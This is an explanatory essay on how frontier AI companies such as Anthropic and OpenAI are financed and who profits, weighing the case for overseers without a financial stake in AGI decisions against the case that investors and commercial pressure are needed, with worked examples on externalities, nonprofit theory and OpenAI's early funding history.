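# Profit motives and decisions about artificial general intelligence: the case for overseers with no financial stake, and the case for capital

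## How frontier AI is financed and who stands to profit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economic work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it more narrowly in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". There is no agreed test for either definition, though the wording can matter in contracts. Under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI (Fortune, 2025).

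Frontier AI companies train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few of them, mainly because compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train AI models and run them for customers) is so expensive. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies are some months behind.

AI companies still make most decisions themselves about how fast to train the next model, how long to test it for dangerous abilities, whether to release it, what sign of trouble would be reason enough to stop, and how much to tell regulators. For example, Anthropic reported in its share filing of November 2026 that internal estimates indicate it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rulebook, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating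 loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Crossing the threshold triggers extra safety rules. The company makes the estimates, and its owners bear the cost if the rules slow it down.

Many of the people who make decisions about artificial general intelligence own shares in the company involved, and some of those holdings are worth billions of dollars. Critics have long argued that people with that much money at stake should not be making these decisions. Others reply that nobody can build frontier systems without investors who expect a return, and that commercial pressure does some good.

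### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and conflicts of interest

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect a board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive. A nonprofit has no such owners. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. It may also own shares in a profit-seeking company, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

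A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, lists three things the directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing does not specify how much weight each should get, so the directors must decide.

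A family example helps explain two more terms, fiduciary duty and conflict of interest. Suppose an aunt looks after money that a grandfather left to her nephew, until the boy turns eighteen. She has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally for his benefit and not her own. (The directors of a nonprofit owe the same kind of loyalty to its purpose.) If she is choosing a flat to buy with the boy's money and has one of her own to sell, she has a conflict of interest, because she could profit from a decision she must make for his benefit. The conflict exists even if she is honest and her flat is a bargain, so the usual remedy is for her to disclose it or let someone else choose.

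A financial stake in an AI company's decision is anything whose value to the decision-maker depends on that decision. Shares are the obvious example, but holdings in a supplier or a large customer also count. A disinterested overseer is a director, trustee or outside body with power over the decision and no such stake.

### Anthropic, a listed company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It raised money privately for five years. Its last private round, in May 2026, brought in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November 2026 it held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

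Anthropic's public offering is reported as either about $81 billion or $93.5 billion, and both figures are correct. The pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026) covered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total in the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026) to $93.5 billion. Of this, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Alongside the offering, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares that carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The previous record for a listing was $75 billion, set by the rocket company SpaceX in June, according to *The millionaires and billionaires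 minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which line of its accounts one reads. The two lines in this table, from the 2 November filing that added the third quarter, differ greatly.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | –$0.7 billion | –$80.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$23.3 billion |
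| Nine months | $33.2 billion | –$1.3 billion | –$104 billion |

Anthropic had its first operating profit, meaning revenue minus the costs of running the business, in the second quarter. It made $974 million, then lost $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that without the charitable charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, the company's adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

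Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss came from an accounting adjustment that involved no cash. Some investors had lent the company money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If a lender puts in $100 and the shares that the loan will turn into rise to $200, the company records a loss of $100 because it now owes something worth more. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an adjustment of this kind.

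In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found from the original October filing that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz also calculated that the company had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available by the end of September, but that figure includes an undrawn credit line and predates the IPO.

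Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. About $70.7 billion is due within a year of the end of September, which the company could pay from what it already holds. But Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off, and thinks the company could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is nearing saturation.

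Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the offering, or slightly less counting the banks' extra shares. Neither stake carries a general vote. The founders hold a special share that carries most of the general vote, and a trust whose members own no stock elects most of the board.

### OpenAI, a company under a foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised outside money through a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and reserved anything above that for the nonprofit. In October 2025 it dropped the caps and turned the operating business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control.

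The announcements that month give a rough breakdown of OpenAI's ownership. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion, which implies a total of about $500 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor valued the Foundation's shares at approximately $130 billion, or about 26%. The remaining 47% or so belonged to employees and other investors. These percentages are as of the restructuring, and they shrink when new investors come in. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, so it stands to gain more than the value of its stake.

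The Foundation itself has a large financial stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026); its grants that year came to about $41 million. Taylor presents the link as an advantage, since the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have to give away. The Foundation's directors are not allowed to keep the gains, but its budget still depends on the success of the company it oversees.

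OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the middle of 2026, when it confidentially filed to go public, as *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). On 1 December *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors had shown less interest than it hoped. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety concerns and weaker investor demand each contributed to the delay in going public.

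### Divisions of larger groups, and the Chinese companies

Google DeepMind is a division of Google and sells no shares of its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funds it from the profits of search advertising and cloud computing. Meta similarly funds its models from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Alphabet and Meta can train a model without first persuading a new investor, and because their share prices depend on many businesses, a delayed model affects them less directly than it would affect the value of Anthropic's shares. Their executives still own stock and answer to a board that shareholders elect.

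xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a less tidy case. Its founder Elon Musk merged it into SpaceX early in 2026, and it now shares a balance sheet with rockets and satellite internet. The $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June is open to its AI work too. Under the name SpaceXAI the group also sells compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

The Chinese companies repeat most of these patterns on a smaller scale. Alibaba develops its Qwen models inside a listed e-commerce and cloud group. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised venture capital, some of it from Alibaba. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is the exception because it developed inside a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose trading profits paid for its early work.

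### How the money reaches people

Founders usually get their shares at the start, when the shares are worth almost nothing. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offering price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable according to the company's filing, as Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

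Employees get their stake as part of their pay. The most common form is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. The right normally vests over several years, so staff who leave early lose the unvested part. Cameron reports from the filings that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91. With the share at $83, an option at that price is worth about $80. If the share had stayed below $2.91, exercising the option would have gained the employee nothing. Staff also held about 1.1 billion awards in other forms.

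Together that makes roughly $235 billion, close to the $232 billion given in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Divided among about 5,300 employees, it comes to about $44 million each, in line with the average of over $40 million in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). The average is misleading, though, because early hires got far more shares at far lower prices. Fore counts at least 400 people with $100 million or more. Cameron cites an estimate of 600, which also puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million. That would be about half the staff.

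These holdings are wealth only on paper until someone buys the shares. Before a company lists, staff can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, often a tender offer, in which the company or chosen investors buy employees' shares at a set price. After it lists, they can sell on the public market, but normally only after a lock-up, a period of some months in which insiders have agreed not to sell. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, together with a chance to sell in the offering itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Existing holders ended up selling only about $2 billion worth, so most of the employees' wealth in the company still depends on the share price, which fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.91 at the close of the second day of trading.

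Anthropic's suppliers can also profit as shareholders. Of the seven companies that bought its non-voting shares, five already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft. The other two, Micron and TSMC, make memory and chips for the whole industry. These companies can earn from Anthropic's growth through both their orders and their shares. Broadcom can also earn from lending. According to Zinner, it supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic loans towards the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of the shares in November.

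Some of this money flows back to the companies that invested it. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that total. Google invested $10 billion, which was deducted from a further $20 billion of financing it had already promised conditionally. Anthropic, in turn, has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Google is thus Anthropic's supplier, one of its largest shareholders and, through Google DeepMind, its rival.

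These companies hold shares without votes, so they have no say in electing Anthropic's directors. Their contracts do give them rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

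## The case for keeping people with a financial stake out of the decisions

OpenAI's founders argued against a profit motive before the organization had a product. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement, wrote that nobody could tell when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own self-interest. OpenAI's *Mission*, an early page on its website, described a staff of 60 who would pursue safe AGI "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

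Critics have since made the same argument against AI companies, including OpenAI. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, wrote in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2025 a group of law professors, economists, campaigners and former OpenAI staff signed another open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a plan under which OpenAI's nonprofit would give up control of the business.

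None of these writers numbered the steps of the argument, but in order they are roughly these:

1. Decisions about building and releasing AGI can do enormous good or harm to people outside the company.
2. In some of those decisions, the choice that pays the company best is not the best choice for everyone.
3. People who stand to profit from a choice are more likely to make it, whether or not they notice the pull of the money.
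4. Outsiders cannot reliably catch and correct the resulting mistakes, because the companies hold most of the information and few people have the legal power to act on it.
5. Capable people without a financial stake exist, and a company can give them the information and authority they need to decide.

The conclusion is that people with a financial stake should not have the final say over these decisions.

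The companies accept the first premise. OpenAI has warned that an AI far more capable than people could do grievous harm to the world if it pursued the wrong goals. Altman has signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Hilton and colleagues supported the fourth premise with what they had seen inside the companies. The companies had information the public lacked about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. At the time, they had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Laws that protect whistleblowers were little help, because they mostly cover people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

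The employees, however, doubted that any "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough. They asked for freedom to speak rather than a different board: an end to agreements that forbid criticism of the company, an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent body, and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed. So one can accept the first four premises and still doubt the fifth.

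### A duty to the mission, and who can enforce it

Not for Private Gain does support a special structure, provided it is legally enforceable. It starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one means to that end, and the end may sometimes require OpenAI to stop building it. Under OpenAI's Charter, for example, if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing with it and start helping it. Few investors would vote for that, so someone who does not answer to investors must have the power to choose it.

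The letter listed six safeguards that the signatories thought the plan put at risk:

- profit comes second to the charitable purpose;
- the leaders have a legal duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce;
- investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest;
- most directors are independent;
- AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit;
- the promise to stop and assist a rival still holds.

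The directors' legal duty matters most, because much of the rest of the case depends on it. Directors of a nonprofit must put its purpose first even if the business earns nothing, and an attorney general can sue them if they do not. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue over how they do this. The signatories expected these shareholders to push directors towards higher returns.

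OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control after all. Later that month, in a follow-up Not for Private Gain letter, some of the original signatories replied that control was not enough. They argued that the nonprofit could dismiss directors of the public benefit corporation who favoured profit, but the replacements would have the same legal duty to balance competing interests and might make the same choice. The signatories also did not expect shareholders to defend the mission. They said that in more than a decade of Delaware's public benefit law, no shareholder had enforced a company's public purpose in any reported case. They wanted the corporation's founding document to state that the mission comes first.

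OpenAI justified its restructuring mainly by saying it could not otherwise attract enough money and talent to keep up with its competitors. The April signatories replied that keeping up helps humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that the best reason to think so was the duty OpenAI proposed to drop. If the worry was that China would build AGI first, they argued, OpenAI could lend its chips and staff to another American company. This is a good answer to a company that claims to be more trustworthy than its rivals, but it does less to address the concern that a nonprofit without a frontier model has little left to oversee.

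Part of the letter's case applies only to OpenAI. The signatories conceded in a note that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had promised something stricter, had raised $130.5 million in donations on that promise, and now wanted to be released from it. Google never made that promise, so a case against Google's executives has to rest on the premises alone.

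Some economists who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth go further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should separate all AI research from the profit motive, and that the core laboratories could become nonprofits under collective ownership. It cites research suggesting that nonprofits and worker-owned companies respond better to people's needs than shareholder-owned ones, but that research is about businesses in general. Much of the argument also depends on the view that growth itself is the problem, which people did not need to believe to sign the two open letters.

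### When the company's risk is smaller than everyone else's

The second premise is about externalities, the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the decider. An example with invented numbers shows how they work.

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. The release would earn its owners $100 billion and bring the rest of the public another $300 billion in benefits, such as cheaper services and better medicines. There is also some chance of disaster. The owners would then lose the company's whole value, $1.75 trillion, but no more, because shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts. Society as a whole, including the owners, would lose $50 trillion.

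The release is worth the risk as long as the gain is bigger than the loss multiplied by the chance of disaster, so the highest acceptable chance of disaster is the gain divided by the loss.

| | Owners | Society | Society, if the public's further gain is $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $100 billion | $400 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| Loss in a disaster | $1.75 trillion | $50 trillion | $50 trillion |
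| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | 5.7% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is 3%, the owners' expected loss is $52.5 billion. They come out $47.5 billion ahead on average, so releasing is in their interest. Society's expected loss is $1.5 trillion against a gain of $400 billion, so it comes out $1.1 trillion behind. The owners can favor a release that harms society on average without lying or misjudging anything, because they are counting only their own money.

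The last column of the table shows the opposite case. If the release would bring the public a further $3 trillion, society should accept a risk of up to 6.2%, and at a 6% risk the company would hold back a model that the public ought to want. Whether the owners are too bold or too cautious depends on how their share of the gains compares with their share of the losses, which is 3.5% in every case. They collect 25% of the gain with the original numbers, which makes them too bold, and only 3.2% with the larger public benefit, which makes them slightly too cautious. The two shares are equal when the public's further gain is about $2.76 trillion, nearly 28 times the company's own gain.

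So the second premise is true of some releases and false of others, and nobody knows the real numbers. Owners would also lose more than their shares in a disaster that killed them, which should make them more careful than the table implies. But they would still bear only part of the full loss, which includes everyone else's lives.

The size of a person's holding makes no difference to this calculation. Someone with 1% of the shares stands to gain $1 billion or lose $17.5 billion, so the highest acceptable chance is again 5.7%. But a larger holding still matters, because it gives money more weight against the other things that person cares about.

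Overseers without shares can also make bad decisions. If they gain nothing from a good release and would be blamed for a bad one, they may block releases too often. The argument for disinterested overseers holds only if they care about the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

### How money could distort a decision

Profit might lead to a bad decision through a knowing trade, a sincere bias or a slow drift. They call for different remedies.

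In a knowing trade, an executive knows that another month of testing might reveal a serious fault, but releases the model anyway because the launch is worth more to her. The calculation above shows why this can be profitable. Critics often mean this when they accuse a company of greed. This kind of decision is also the easiest to deter, because a person who knows she is risking other people's safety can fear a lawsuit or a leaked email.

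Self-serving bias is harder to deal with. The executive looks at an ambiguous test result and honestly concludes that the model is safe, though she would have been more worried if she had owned no shares. Researchers have run experiments in other fields to test how common this is. If it happens at AI companies, penalties will do little because she does not think she is doing anything wrong, and asking her to try harder to be fair will not help much either. The straightforward remedy is to have someone else decide, so the case for disinterested overseers depends heavily on this bias. It can easily arise in AI because there is often no agreed way to interpret a safety test. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI anticipated a problem of this kind and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

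The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who both signed the April 2025 letter, call the slow kind amoral drift. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, is about public companies whose shareholders care about more than money. Suppose shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to save money by dumping waste in a river. A shareholder who owns a few of the company's millions of shares would rather keep the river clean, but her shares won't decide the outcome, so she may as well take the extra money. If enough shareholders think like this, the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid may start dumping the waste themselves, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

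The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies, which were then still private and faced little risk of a hostile takeover. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, when the main threat came from employees and suppliers, because the companies had paid them in shares and could not run without them. It calls these groups "superstakeholders".

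An employee paid only a salary has reason to prefer a steady company, since he might lose his job if a reckless one failed. Owning shares gives him a reason to welcome risk, because he receives part of any gains. The gains at OpenAI were large. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. If a board angers such employees, they may leave for a competitor, and a supplier such as Microsoft can offer them jobs or withdraw computing power. The chapter uses these pressures to explain the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, while acknowledging that its account is partly speculation.

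Drift can also happen through who joins and who leaves, even if nobody gives in to pressure. A company of 100 people might start with 50 who are cautious. If a fifth of the remaining cautious employees leave each year, and people who want faster growth replace them, only about 16 cautious employees will be left after five years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Investors sort themselves in a similar way, since those who think the warnings are overblown can put their money into companies with fewer rules and higher expected returns.

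The Harvard chapter considers some remedies and finds problems with each. A company could give staff extra shares for meeting safety goals, but this requires measuring safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, possibly before the worst dangers appear. The timing matters less if those dangers are close. The company could instead pay staff with money borrowed on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission, but too few lenders may want to make such loans. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

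Choosing directors without shares may not solve this problem, because a director who owns none may still depend on 5,000 colleagues who do. Anthropic's stock market listing brings back some of the pressures that Hart and Zingales described. The founders' special share and the trust that elects most directors make a hostile takeover unlikely, but every employee can now see each day, from the share price, what a delay would cost.

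### Why a ban on distributing profit might help

The best-known theory of why nonprofits exist, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980, suggests how a legal form might weaken the profit motive. Suppose you give $100 to feed people in a famine in a distant country. You cannot see whether the food arrives. The owner of an ordinary company could send $60 worth and keep the rest, and you would probably never find out. People who run a nonprofit are not allowed to keep the difference, so they have less reason to cheat and you have more reason to trust them. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, because a contract is little use when the buyer cannot check whether the seller has kept it. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives famine relief and nursing care as typical cases.

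Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a simple mathematical model. A founder first chooses whether the firm will be a nonprofit. The firm then sells something at an agreed price, and the founder decides its quality afterwards. The buyer cannot prove in court that the quality is poor. Every cut in quality saves money, but it also troubles the founder's conscience or harms their reputation.

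The founder of an ordinary firm keeps each dollar she saves. The founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on things like a nicer office or longer holidays, so it is worth only *d* dollars to her, where *d* is less than one. Let *c′(q)* be the cost of the last bit of quality, and *b* be how much leaving it out would trouble a founder's conscience, measured in dollars. The founder of an ordinary firm improves quality until *c′(q) = b*, while the nonprofit founder continues until *d × c′(q) = b*. Since each further improvement costs more than the one before, the nonprofit founder provides higher quality.

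For example, suppose a cut in quality would save 10 but trouble the manager's conscience as much as losing 6 would. A manager at an ordinary firm, who values the saving at the full 10, would make the cut. A nonprofit manager who values the saving at half, or 5, would not, because 5 is less than 6.

The ban on distributing profit changes the outcome only when the manager's conscience weighs against the cut by between 5 and 10. If it weighs against the cut by 4, she makes the cut in either kind of firm, and if by 11, she makes it in neither. The size of the saving matters too. If the cut saved 100 and her conscience still weighed against it by 6, the nonprofit manager would value the saving at 50 and go ahead. When a delayed AI model could cost billions, halving the temptation may still leave a strong one. A director on a fixed fee, who gets nothing from the saving, is much safer. Glaeser and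 Shleifer note that nonprofits often choose board members who cannot enjoy the perks or do not want them.

A nonprofit manager can also want money for good reasons. A foundation director who sees each extra dollar as vaccines for children may value it as highly as any shareholder would. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could have the same motive.

The evidence on whether nonprofits behave better is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a finding by the economist Burton Weisbrod that profit-seeking nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients quiet. But studies of hospitals have had trouble finding differences in quality. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that quality patients cannot check may also be hard for researchers to measure. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

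*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the whole approach on the grounds that cutting quality usually saves effort as well as money, and nonprofit managers want to avoid effort as much as anyone. Suppose the cut in the example also spares the manager work worth 2 to her. The benefit to her rises from 5 to 7, which is enough to outweigh her conscience, so she makes the cut. Hwang and Lund (2025) also see limits to Hansmann's theory. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), they say that the theory once explained a great deal but that the world has changed.

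The theory also fits AI imperfectly because Hansmann's nonprofit protects buyers and donors, who can choose whether to deal with it. A dangerous model could harm many people who never bought anything from its maker. Because these people cannot reward a careful company by paying it more, founders have less commercial reason to choose the nonprofit form. They would have to choose it out of conviction or because a law requires it.

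Two limits of Glaeser and Shleifer's 2001 model apply to OpenAI. Nonprofit status reassures people only if the founder cannot later turn the firm into an ordinary company and collect the profits. And a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder would give up so much money. OpenAI was founded on donations and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Glaeser and Shleifer were explaining how founders choose at the start, not what they do later, but by the same reasoning such a company would have more reason to loosen its nonprofit restrictions as its potential profits grew.

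### Judges and trustees

The law already keeps people with a financial stake out of some decisions. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. American federal judges must step aside from a case if they own even a single share in one of the parties. Similarly, under trust law, if the aunt in the earlier example sells her own flat to the nephew's fund without permission, the nephew can usually have the sale undone without proving that the price was unfair.

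Rules that exclude people with a financial stake make sense even if most of those people are honest, because it is hard to find out whether money has influenced someone and usually easy to find someone else. Replacing a judge, for example, takes a court only a little time.

Excluding people with a financial stake from decisions about AGI could also exclude much of the relevant expertise, because many of the people who understand a frontier model well enough to judge it work for AI companies and are paid in shares. The law makes an exception for a similar difficulty by letting a judge hear a case when every available judge would have the same interest in it. Conflicts would also come up more often for the chief executive of an AI company, who would have to step aside from much of the job, than for an official with a stake in a single purchase. A workable rule would have to pick out a few decisions,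 such as whether to release a model or halt its training. OpenAI tried something like this in 2019, when it allowed only directors without a stake to vote on conflicts between investors and the mission.

Whether shares create a conflict of interest depends on whom the person deciding is supposed to serve. Ordinary companies often want their directors to own shares, because directors work for the shareholders and will gain and lose alongside them. In a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, the same shares conflict with the directors' duty. A public benefit corporation is somewhere in between. Anyone who says that directors of AI companies should own no shares is therefore taking a view about what those companies are for.

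### Motives and reasons

A natural objection is that this case attacks people's motives and ignores their reasons. If an executive argues that a model is safe, the executive's financial stake doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, just as a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is valid whether or not a billionaire wrote it.

That is a fair reply to a critic who dismisses a published argument because its author owns shares, but it works less well when outsiders cannot check the argument. When a company says that its tests found nothing alarming, most people have to take its word. They can reasonably ask whether the company stands to gain, as a jury can with a witness whose account it cannot check. Hilton and colleagues complained about this gap between what the companies knew and what everyone else could see.

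Another problem with the objection is that the rule has to be in place before the decision. When a company chooses who will decide on next year's model, it can't yet assess the reasons those people will give, so it has to go by what it knows about them. For the same reason, a football league does not let a team's owner referee its matches, however fair-minded he may be.

But a financial stake does not show that a particular decision was wrong. Executives with billions in shares may have been right to release every model they released, and anyone who disagrees has to name the model and say what was wrong with it. Critics have interests too. Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission, owns a competing AI company, so there is good reason to check his claims against OpenAI's public founding documents.

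## The case that frontier AI needs investors and commercial pressure

Musk was also one of the first people at OpenAI to doubt that a nonprofit could pay for AGI. That doubt is now the best-known argument for financing AI with investors' money. Defenders of profit-seeking companies usually add three more arguments, each of which could be true without the others. They say that only a company at the frontier can influence how AI develops, that customers, insurers and courts punish unsafe products, and that competition lowers prices and spreads power.

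### How OpenAI's founders gave up on donations

When Altman proposed a nonprofit in November 2015, he wanted the release of any technology that might endanger humanity to require its board's approval. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI chose which emails to include and blacked out parts of them while Musk was suing it, so it may have left out material that helps his side.

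Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce $1 billion. Fortune (2024) quotes his promise to cover whatever other donors did not.

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion pledged. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) lists $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and a little over $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cash was about 14% of the $1 billion, and the cash and credits together were about 24%. The founders had said at the start that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years, so the shortfall was not simply a broken promise. But their estimate of how much money they needed was growing much faster than the donations.

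In February 2016 Sutskever thought that large computer clusters mattered less than ideas from top researchers, but by June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Extra machines had once let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Then researchers learned to join hundreds of chips together and run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time, which let richer laboratories do work that poorer ones could not do at all.

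Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 the following year, at a cost of up to $18 million, which donors could have covered. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought the total needed for AGI might approach $10 billion. Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018 and turn into a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks.

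By September the founders had agreed on a for-profit company but not on who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted more than half the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but then wrote to him that the terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI, even though one of OpenAI's aims was to prevent an AGI dictatorship.

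In the same email they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They thought their own shares were good enough, so they had not objected to Musk's control. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from a court order, that Brockman's private notes from that month include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sutskever's argument about computers holds up whatever the two men hoped to earn. But they had personal reasons to like its conclusion, and by their own account those reasons affected how they negotiated.

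Musk stopped paying, and said he would be a fool to provide free funding for what might become someone else's start-up. OpenAI recounted in a post about the dispute that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. In a later post, *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI maintains that Brockman and Sutskever would have stayed with the nonprofit if it could have raised enough money.

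In early 2018 Musk proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, with a starting budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. The founders also considered selling a new cryptocurrency but dropped the idea. Brockman, who had been talking to possible backers, reported that they had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately."

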